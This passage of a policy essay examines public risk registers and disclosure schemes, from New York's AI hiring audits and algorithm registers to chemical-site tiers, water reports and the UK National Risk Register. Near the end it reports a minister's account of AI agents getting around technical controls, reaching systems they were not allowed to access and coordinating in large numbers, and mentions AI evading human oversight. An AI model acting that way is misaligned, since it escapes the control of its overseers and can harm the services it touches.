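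The audit measures bias with an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might then be sued under other laws.

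Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how easily job seekers could find this information. In late 2023 they had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of these employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to employers of shop staff or warehouse workers.

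The law had been in force for only about four months when the students searched, but a later, much longer search found a similar pattern. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had one. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening.

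### Why a missing audit proves so little

Neither study can show that most employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Two companies could use identical software to score applicants, and the law would cover only the one that treated the score as the most important factor. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules cover its tool, and outsiders cannot see how much weight it gives the score.

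An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may use one and believe that the law does not cover it. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others should. When the team contacted employers to check its findings, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

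If deployers could decide which of their systems belonged in a register of AI risks, readers could not tell whether an empty register came from a careful organisation with no risky systems or a careless one that had never looked. Community Risk Registers mostly avoid this problem because residents know if their area has a river and would notice if the register left out flooding. Few people know which software their employer or council uses, so they would be less likely to notice a missing AI system.

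Wright and colleagues suggest defining the scope by a tool's purpose, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however much weight the employer gives it. This would cover some tools with little influence on decisions, but it would also let outsiders interpret a missing audit. They also recommend collecting audits centrally in a standard format. Each employer now posts its own, and Gerchick and colleagues found that new audits often replaced old ones at the same web address, which makes it hard to tell whether a tool has improved.

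The published results probably overstate how fair the tools are. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright's team found, all but nine were above 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, perhaps because it had stopped using the tool.

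Employers have good reason to hide a bad audit result. Fines for failing to post an audit could reach about $550,000 a year if the city imposed the top fine every day for one violation, while a discrimination case might cost far more. The incentive to hide the result grows with the harm the tool does. A risk register for AI would give deployers the same incentive unless the penalty for leaving out a serious risk exceeded the cost of admitting it.

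The audits can also leave out the people most exposed to bias. The city lets auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small samples produce unreliable ratios. This removed 20% of the ratios in the published reports, mostly for Indigenous groups. Some applicants' race and sex are also unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that many tools with acceptable results could have ratios below 0.8, depending on which groups those applicants belonged to.

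### Who checked the employers?

In the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law, the city hardly checked the audits that companies published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department in charge had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

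This is partly because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints to decide where to look, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, the helpline sent 75% of them to the wrong place. Even correct routing might not have helped much, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

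The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could be especially useful, because an inspector who watches a recruiter at work can see how much the score influences the recruiter. It is too early to tell how often the department will ask for them.

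The city government's list of its own AI tools has a similar weakness. City & State (2026), a publication about New York politics, reported in August that a state audit had criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. The city responded that its March list contained a record number. A list can grow every year and still miss tools that agencies do not recognise as AI or would prefer not to mention.

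### The UK, Dutch and US registers

The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template and public collection of records in which public bodies explain how and why they use algorithmic tools. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes the standard's two tiers as levels of detail, with a plain-language summary for the public and fuller information for experts. Public bodies fill in the same form for dangerous and harmless tools, and the tiers don't require additional safeguards for either.

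The UK collection has grown quickly since the government made publishing records mandatory for central departments and many of their associated bodies. A committee of MPs counted 33 records in January 2025. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool they had identified as in scope that March. The target excluded associated public bodies and depended on departments identifying their own tools correctly.

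Councils and police forces do not have to publish records under the standard, although they may choose to. A council's housing software could therefore affect thousands of residents without having a published record. Central government's records have had gaps too. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that an internal review had found bias in a system the benefits department used to look for fraud. The department had published no record of the system when campaigners obtained the review under freedom of information law.

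The Dutch experience is similar. Das and colleagues list Amsterdam and Helsinki, which published algorithm registers in 2020, among the first cities to do so. The Dutch national government followed in late 2022. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems. Only 5% were in the national register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Unlike the New York studies, this audit had a good estimate of the total number of systems, because the auditors asked the organisations directly. It still relied on their answers, so the true share in the register may have been even lower.

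US federal agencies have published lists of their AI uses under a presidential order from December 2020, with exemptions for defence and intelligence. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported uses gave incomplete or inaccurate information in their lists. A year later, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

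In April 2025 the White House budget office introduced a single "high-impact" category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements by then. As written, this rule is stronger than those of the UK or Dutch registers.

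However, each US agency decides which of its uses are high-impact. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to the agency's work. Some flexibility makes sense, since suspending a tool that helps find missing children could do more harm than good. The agency must report its waivers to the budget office and publish a summary, so outsiders can see that it made an exception, but they have no similar way to spot a system the agency wrongly left out of the high-impact category.

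Mandatory publication can also produce documents that few people would find useful. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes University of Sydney research that found many agencies' statements were hard to find or not very informative.

### What registers make possible

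Defenders of registers can reasonably reply that critics relied on the registers to find these problems. The Comptroller's staff could check the city's work because employers had posted their audits. Outsiders can see the problems with the Canadian benefits model because the department published every answer and the points for each one. A private risk assessment might have had the same flaws without anyone outside the organisation finding them.

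In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped pupils from sitting their exams, a UK algorithm that estimated their grades favoured private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI* argues that secrecy made this and similar controversies worse, and that publishing information early would have helped people identify the risks before the tools went into use. This is plausible for exam grades, because teachers and statisticians would have had good reason to study the method, but an obscure tool for sorting benefit claims might get no such attention.

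Registers may also help the organisations that fill them in. The Canadian government hopes its register will stop departments from building the same thing twice. Canadian officials told the World Privacy Forum that bringing together people from different professions had improved the impact assessments. Wright and colleagues think the best hope for Local Law 144 is that it makes employers pause, measure the results of their tools and ask whether they need the tools. Benefits like these are hard to measure, because a department that drops a bad idea halfway through an assessment may never publish anything about it.

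### Has any deployer changed a system?

A few registers have changed what deployers do, and the best evidence comes from New York. One employer told Wright's team that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city to comply with the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had become wary of the tools. Dropping the tools may not have reduced discrimination, because an employer could have replaced a mildly biased tool with a more biased manager, and the law does not require anyone to audit human recruiters.

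Other employers may have changed how they describe their tools instead. According to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, lawmakers narrowed the scope of Local Law 144 late in the drafting. An employer can avoid the law by giving the tool's score slightly less weight than some other factor. This slightly reduces the tool's influence over who gets the job, but applicants are no better off if the employer changes only its written policy.

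Amsterdam is a clearer example of a city withdrawing a harmful system. In 2023 it piloted Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications officials should investigate. The city had already found and corrected bias in the model, but in the pilot the corrected version was biased against different groups, so the city abandoned it. Amsterdam had been publishing an algorithm register for three years by then, and its habit of openness may have helped. But officials stopped because of the pilot's results, so the case is better evidence for testing than for registers.

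Canada's directive requires departments to apply more safeguards to a Level III system than to a Level I system, but showing that these rules work would require comparing outcomes. Researchers could compare the error rates and successful appeals of systems just below the 26% threshold with those of systems just above it, since the two groups should be similar except for their safeguards. By August 2024, only 22 assessments had been published, so too few systems were near the threshold for this comparison. The directive already requires departments to publish information on how effective their systems are, so the data could exist once there are enough assessments.

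## When does publishing risk information make organisations safer?

Publishing risk information has probably made US drinking water safer and may have helped to reduce industrial pollution. The evidence for other schemes is weaker than their popularity suggests, and researchers have seriously challenged the most famous result, that restaurant hygiene grades kept people out of hospital. Some older schemes have run for decades, and economists have compared the organisations they cover with similar ones outside them. AI registers are too new and incomplete for studies of this kind.

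### How chemical sites get their tier

Laws on major chemical sites already combine tiers with requirements to publish risk information. In Britain, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), or COMAH, set a site's tier by how many tonnes of dangerous substances it holds. For the most acutely toxic category, the lower tier starts at 5 tonnes and the upper tier at 20. For the next category, the thresholds are 50 and 200 tonnes.

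Operators must also calculate each stock as a fraction of its threshold and add the fractions together. A site with 12 tonnes of the most toxic category and 100 tonnes of the next has 60% of one upper-tier threshold and 50% of the other. The total is 110%, so the site is in the upper tier even though neither stock would put it there alone.

Under the COMAH Regulations, every operator must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. Upper-tier operators must also send the regulator a safety report and test an emergency plan, and the local authority normally plans for the area outside the site. The regulator examines the report and must stop a site from operating if the safety measures are seriously deficient. A very high rating in a Community Risk Register has no comparable consequences.

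The public gets a much simpler account. HSE's *Public information on establishments subject to COMAH 2015* is an online register of information that operators supply, with more detail for upper-tier sites. It covers what each site does, the hazards of its substances and how people nearby will be warned. Lower-tier operators had no duty to provide public information before 2015, according to Oil & Gas UK's *COMAH and Hazardous Substances Legislation*.

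A chemical site's tier depends on how much of the chemical it holds, not on the operator's opinion of how likely an accident is. To lower its tier, a company has to remove some of the chemical, whereas a Canadian department can lower its AI system's level by answering a question differently. If the company cuts its stock from 20 tonnes to 19 to avoid the upper tier, at least slightly less can escape. Tonnage is still a crude measure, since 19 tonnes beside a school may be more dangerous than 25 tonnes in an empty valley.

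The US Risk Management Program takes the neighbours into account. Under EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996), a rule from the Environmental Protection Agency, it covers sites where a process contains more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. Each process then falls into one of three levels, which South Carolina DHEC's *Program Levels Determine Requirements* and a summary by Rhode Island DEM, both state regulators, explain:

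| Level | Which processes | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | The worst case would not reach the public, there has been no accidental release in five years, and local responders have an emergency plan | Analyse the worst case and report five years of accidents |
| Program 2 | Any process outside Programs 1 and 3 | Also analyse a more realistic release and run a basic prevention programme |
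| Program 3 | Processes that fail the Program 1 tests and are in a listed industry or under federal process safety rules | The same analyses, with a fuller prevention programme |

The company calculates its own worst case, but EPA sets the assumptions. For a toxic gas, the company must assume that its largest vessel empties within ten minutes in almost still air, then calculate how far a harmful concentration would travel. It cannot qualify for Program 1 by arguing that such a release is very unlikely. Some companies may prefer a higher program level, because Rhode Island's regulator suggests choosing one to show the community their prevention work.

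EHS Today's *RMP Law Reduces Most Propane Rules* reports that the U.S. Congress feared terrorists would misuse these worst-case results if they appeared on the internet. In August 1999, the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* restricted public access to them for a year while the government wrote permanent rules. Supporters quoted in the Congressional Record called the Act a balance between informing local citizens and protecting national security.

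EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) sets out the permanent rules. People can read paper copies in federal reading rooms but cannot photocopy them, and they can look up only a limited number of distant sites each month. Residents can therefore still learn about nearby plants, but a researcher would struggle to compare hundreds of them.

The 1999 Act also removed flammable fuels such as propane from the programme when retailers hold them for sale as fuel. The industry had argued that these fuels never belonged with toxic chemicals. A measured threshold makes a site's tier harder to dispute, but companies can still lobby over which hazards the rules cover.

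Neither scheme is good evidence for the effect of publication alone, because each combined publication with inspections and safety duties. If accidents became rarer, any of the three could be the reason.

### Did factories really pollute less?

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a purer test of disclosure because it does not itself limit releases. Since 1987, factories have had to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by 37% between 1988 and 1993, and by another 10% over the next five years.

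Some of that fall probably had other causes, such as air pollution rules and a voluntary EPA programme that covered 17 of the chemicals. The economist Bui studied individual oil refineries and concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the fall but was not the only cause. Refineries' toxic releases were closely related to regulation of their other pollutants.

Some of the reported fall may not have happened. Factories usually estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and in the 1990s EPA inspected only about 3% of factories each year. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with data from EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measured concentrations. It also tested the reports against Benford's law, a pattern in many sets of numbers in which about 30% start with 1 and fewer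 than 5% start with 9. Factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that the estimates were inaccurate.

Self-reported data can become more accurate, as Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found for lead emissions in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*. Reporting errors can also make a factory look worse than it is. ProPublica reporters investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it was a false alarm.

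Even an accurate total can be misleading, because a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another. In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2009) compared what US states did with the inventory data. Factories released fewer pounds in states that simply distributed the data, but the risk to health hardly changed. Bae and colleagues found significant reductions in health risk in states that processed the data for readers. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that after the EPA added chemicals to the list, large firms cut their total emissions but did not significantly cut the most harmful ones.

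Disclosure can also move harm to places where it is less visible. A separate US programme requires power plants to report greenhouse gases if they emit more than 25,000 tons. Niskanen Center's *Public Disclosure Affects Emission Rates at Fossil Fuel Fired Power Plants* describes research on companies that own plants on both sides of that threshold. These companies reduced emission rates at their reporting plants, but rates at their smaller plants rose by 25% to 60%.

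The benefits of the toxics inventory were uneven too. On average, fewer polluting factories and more clean ones opened in the counties it identified as among the dirtiest. This effect was strongest in high-income areas and reversed in low-income ones.

### Drinking water reports

The best evidence that disclosure works comes from drinking water regulation. Since 1999, US community water suppliers have had to produce an annual report on contaminants and any violations of legal limits. Suppliers with 500 customers or fewer only have to provide it on request. Larger ones must publish it, those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it to households, and those with at least 100,000 must also put it online.

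*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) used these differences to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. It compared the change in violations at suppliers that had to mail reports with the change at smaller suppliers. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. The mailing rule reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

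*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) used national data on 46,900 water suppliers from 1990 to 2001. It compared suppliers with more than 500 customers to smaller ones with similar ownership, water sources and past violations. The duty to publish reduced health violations by 0.039 per supplier per year, a third of the average rate, and the effect lasted through the four years of data after the duty began.

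The researchers also tested for false effects by pretending that the policy had started in each year from 1994 to 1997, and found none. They found no evidence that suppliers had reduced bacteria by adding so much disinfectant that they broke the limits on its carcinogenic by-products, although such violations were rare. Results for mailing and online posting depended on the statistical model, so disclosure itself seems to have mattered more than its format.

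However, the effect disappeared when Baker and colleagues looked only at suppliers with fewer than 10,000 customers and fully controlled for size, so the larger suppliers may explain much of it. Federal records are also incomplete. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations.

Suppliers can also avoid a violation without cleaning the water. Under the bacteria rule then in force, a large supplier broke the limit if more than 5% of its monthly samples tested positive. A supplier with three positives in 40 samples was over the limit at 7.5%, but 20 more clean samples would bring the rate down to exactly 5%, which was within it. *Sampling out* (Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, 2009) found evidence that some Massachusetts suppliers were doing this. UMass Amherst describes another suspicious pattern, in which clusters in reported lead levels almost disappeared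 after the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, brought more scrutiny.

*Beyond Violations* (Poli, Couleau and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking first whether a supplier reports at all, then whether it took enough samples, and only then how many violations it had. A supplier with no recorded violations may have no data. The same order of checks would suit an AI register.

Customers can rarely switch water suppliers, so it is not obvious why a supplier would respond to disclosure. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead suggest that political pressure is the likeliest reason. They doubt that suppliers learned anything from the reports, because suppliers were already reporting violations to the state. But in the national data, the effect of disclosure did not vary consistently with customers' income, education, race or politics, which would be surprising if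 suppliers were reacting to political pressure.

Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that compiling the reports led suppliers to improve their processes, though they could not test this directly. If so, a register can help even if few outsiders read it. However, water suppliers already had to meet legal limits, and Bennear and Olmstead saw disclosure as a complement to regulation.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

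Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in January 1998, after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas scores had made no difference to revenue before the cards.

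The hospital result mattered because a fall in illness suggested that kitchens really were cleaner, whereas better grades could have come from inspectors becoming more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business. Nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that the illness finding came up in 61% of the debates it identified.

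Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found a better explanation for the fall. Southern California had suffered one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks before grading began, and cases were already declining. The original method also showed almost the same fall in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues used southern California as the comparison and allowed separate trends for foodborne and other digestive illnesses, the estimate changed from a 24% fall to a 2% rise, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

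Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, where they maintained that the decline held relative to California as a whole. They accepted that it was not significant relative to the rest of southern California, but suggested that restaurants there might also have improved because of the Los Angeles rules. That is possible, but the outbreak seems a more natural explanation, because admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994.

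Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and customers probably respond to a clear grade. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp displayed hygiene scores in San Francisco, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. But without the hospital result, most of the evidence for cleaner kitchens in Los Angeles comes from inspectors' scores, which could have risen because inspectors graded more leniently.

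A public score can also do harm. Ho and colleagues cite research which concluded that report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A deployer might similarly improve its published error rate by keeping difficult cases away from its AI system. That could be a sensible safeguard, or it could mean a worse service for the people with those cases.

### Risk descriptions without numbers

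Many organisations would rather describe a risk than measure it. Since 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most listed companies to describe their main risk factors in annual reports, but not to estimate how likely each one is. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the typical annual report roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013 and contained more boilerplate. Risk factor disclosures were one of the main reasons for the growth.

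Some of these descriptions are informative. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how often companies mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts, and found that investors reacted more strongly to specific disclosures. Both studies measured what investors learned, not whether the companies became safer.

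A general warning can conceal a known problem. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of users' data as a hypothetical risk when it knew the misuse had already happened. A deployer could similarly conceal known bias by listing "possible bias" in its register after its own tests had found it.

### Documents that reassure without protecting

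In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke explains why organisations write plans that are unlikely to work, which he calls "fantasy documents". These plans cover disasters that planners have too little experience to understand, and serve mainly to persuade others that the organisation is in control.

One of Clarke's main cases is the oil industry's plan for spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. The industry promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the equipment took about 14 hours to arrive, partly because the response barge was out of service. Clarke also examined the evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island and American plans for surviving a nuclear war.

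Clarke accepts that planning can work when organisations have relevant experience, so his argument applies much less to a town that floods every few years. His detailed case studies show how a plan can win approval without being realistic, but he picked extreme cases, so they cannot show how common such plans are. A failed plan may also look more absurd in hindsight than it did when people wrote it. Writing even a poor plan may introduce people who will later need to work together.

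Some evidence suggests that compulsory planning helps. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted rules that required factories to review their processes and set goals and procedures for reducing toxic risks. *Are management-based regulations effective?* used data on about 31,000 plants and found a measurable improvement in their environmental performance. Part of the evidence came from the factories' own reports to the toxics inventory, so it has the same accuracy problems as that scheme.

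In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself, because systems leave records that are easy to inspect. Organisations then put their effort into producing good records. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he adds that staff increasingly manage the risk to their own reputations by writing documents that will protect them if something goes wrong. Canada's practice of giving AI systems points for documented procedures is open to the first criticism.

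Power draws on examples from company accounts, universities, hospitals and government, but his work is more theory than measurement. Critics object that he uses "audit" so broadly that his claims are hard to test. The water studies are evidence against a strong version of his theory, because a duty to write a report apparently reduced violations. Yet some suppliers in the same industry took extra samples to improve their records, much as Power would expect. A reporting duty can evidently produce both real and cosmetic improvements.

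### Would disclosure work for AI deployment?

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, argue that disclosure works when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when organisations notice and respond. Their model example was the Los Angeles grade cards, so part of their evidence is now in doubt. They also expected the water reports to lose their effect over time, but this did not happen in the four years Baker's team studied. Still, the older schemes suggest that disclosure is more likely to work when it reports a measurable quantity, its entries are comparable and its readers can act on it.

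An AI deployer could easily measure some quantities, such as how many people its system makes decisions about each year. An inspector could check that number against the system's logs, much as they could check the contents of a chemical tank. Volume alone would be a bad guide to severity, because a system that advises on 200 child protection cases matters more than one that sorts 200,000 emails. COMAH deals with a similar problem by setting lower thresholds for more dangerous substances.

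Error rates are more informative but harder to measure. Staff can recalculate a random sample of benefit claims to see how often the system was wrong, but an employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Deployers could also copy the water suppliers and add easy cases to the sample until the rate looks acceptable, so someone else would have to set the sampling method.

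Making entries comparable may be the hardest part. US water suppliers all have to meet the same federal limits, but two councils with identical software could have different error rates because one receives more complicated claims. A single grade would hide that difference in claims. Leslie gave a similar warning about grading health insurers, whose customers want different things (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). He also worried that insurers would try to improve their grade even if it used the wrong criteria.

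Entries would have to be recent as well. EPA published its analysis of 2023 toxic releases in August 2025 (EPA, *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives*, 2025). A deployer might replace its model several times in that time, and readers would be comparing systems no longer in use. Each entry would need at least a date and the system's version.

The people affected by an AI system often have little power to act on a register entry. Someone who needs housing support cannot switch councils the way a diner can switch restaurants. Water customers are in much the same position, yet violations still fell, so a register might work if managers, regulators or other buyers of the software respond to it. For example, a hospital could read another hospital's results before signing a contract.

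Managers at a deployer may be less able to fix a problem than managers at a water company, who control their own treatment process. A council that buys its software usually cannot retrain the model, although it can add human checks, press the developer for changes or stop using the system. Water suppliers also have a legal limit for each regulated contaminant, so they know when to act, but a council that finds its system wrongly refuses 4% of housing claims usually has no agreed limit to compare that with.

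## Who could tell a deployer how likely an AI failure is, and what could it publish?

AI deployers in the UK have no close equivalent of the likelihood figures that central government gives emergency responders. Incident databases, developers' test results and expert surveys can help a deployer work out what might go wrong, but they don't show how often one hospital's software will make errors on referrals. The hospital's own records would usually be the best evidence of that. A deployer could publish most of what it learned from its records and give the rest, such as security weaknesses it has not yet fixed, only to a regulator.

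### Where responders get their figures

The Cabinet Office's 2012 guidance describes an annual document, the Local Risk Assessment Guidance, in which central government gives a likelihood for each common type of hazard and threat. The body that knows a hazard best supplies its figure, such as the Environment Agency for coastal flooding. Responders can adapt only the figures for hazards, which makes sense because a county council can measure its own river but cannot see the intelligence on a terrorist group. A companion document gives planning figures for the consequences that many emergencies share.

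The Cabinet Office's sample entry for a fire at a gas terminal shows how specific this help can be. It describes a fire that affects an area up to 3 kilometres around the site, kills up to 500 people and puts 1,500 in hospital. The entry also has space for the reasoning behind the likelihood and for local variations. An assessor whose local terminal is small and remote can therefore disagree with specific figures.

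Government departments produce the national scores. Once officials had agreed on a worst-case scenario, departments entered its likelihood and impacts in a spreadsheet, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. They could draw on expert groups in subjects such as cyber security, economics and human behaviour. An official told a UK Parliament committee that each forum in England also has a government adviser who helps it align its local assessments with the national one.

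No UK body does all this for AI deployers, but a sector body could do part of it. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers the likelihood and impact of selected health threats over five years in more detail than the national register. An AI version might give the range of error rates that hospitals have measured in referral-sorting software, and the conditions that raise those rates. Even a wide range would help a small organisation get started, and a deployer that claimed a much lower rate would have to explain why.

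### AI in the National Risk Register

The UK government treats AI as a long-term risk of its own and as something that makes other risks worse. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials still assess AI's own impact separately, as a chronic risk, and the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has one entry on the use and capability of AI and another on dependence on global technology companies.

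The UK government's guide to the register says AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and letting less skilled people carry them out. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) links the spread of AI to new entries for cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. None of the additions it announces is a failure of an AI system in ordinary use.

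AI first appeared in the register in 2023, when the government described its risks as both chronic and acute, according to Tech Monitor. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister replied that the government kept all risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The guide to the July edition doesn't mention a loss-of-control scenario.

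The chronic category suits gradual changes, such as the effect of AI on jobs. It is a poor fit for a faulty update that makes a benefits system refuse thousands of valid claims in a day, because that failure would be sudden and need a quick response.

The closest thing to a usable figure comes from the new entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. The guide's risk matrix puts its likelihood at 5% to 25% over five years and rates its impact as significant. A hospital could use this to plan for losing many of its digital tools at once, including any that use AI. But the figure is for a national worst-case scenario, and it doesn't cover software that keeps running and gives wrong answers. The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool and not a prediction.

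### What ministers announced in autumn 2026

On 7 September the AI minister told Parliament about several incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, reported that agents had got around technical controls, reached real-world systems they were not supposed to access and, in one case, coordinated in their hundreds over several days. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had reported incidents. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to agent incidents. It would also consider whether its cyber security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code should do more about autonomous systems.

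These incidents are good evidence of what agents can do, but not of how often they would do it in an ordinary workplace. All of them happened during testing or development, and some of the testers had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Narayan thought that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. If so, the likelihood depends heavily on the deployer's own controls, and a single national figure would be too high for careful organisations and too low for careless ones. Formal compliance may not reliably show which organisations are careful, since the affected organisations had all met their jurisdictions' cyber security standards.

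The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) followed on 12 October. It said ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to get serious AI incidents and near misses identified and reported. They would also look at protecting hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight, and would support work to check developers' claims about their models.

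Near-miss reports could be especially valuable because near misses are usually more common than disasters, and a regulator could spot a pattern in them before anyone died. But the government had not settled the details by October. The bill concerns critical services such as health, energy and transport, so an employer's hiring software would probably fall outside any duty it created.

### What incident reports and system cards leave out

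The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review commissioned by the UK government, recommends incident reporting to gather more evidence, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Existing public databases of AI incidents depend largely on press coverage and volunteers. A fatal accident involving a driverless car will probably get into one, but a wrongly refused benefit claim probably won't, because the claimant may not know that software was involved.

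These databases also lack a reliable count of how often people use each system. Ten reports about one product could mean ten failures in a thousand uses or ten in ten million. A deployer can use the databases to identify possible failures, but needs another source to estimate how often they happen.

Developers publish a different kind of evidence in system cards, which describe a model, the tests they ran on it and the weaknesses they found. A card might help a hospital reject a model that often gives dangerous medical advice. But the developer has not tested that model with the hospital's instructions, its patient records and the staff who will check the output, sometimes at the end of a night shift.

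*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such tests more generally. A test can show that a model is capable of something, but a failed attempt does not show that the model is incapable of it, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Controlled tests also cover a limited set of scenarios, and people who use the system will come up with others.

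Using a model's test results to predict its effects on people is still a research problem. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing and predicting downstream impacts separately from evaluating systems.

### What 272 experts thought

The most striking published figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries by MIT and its partners. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own.

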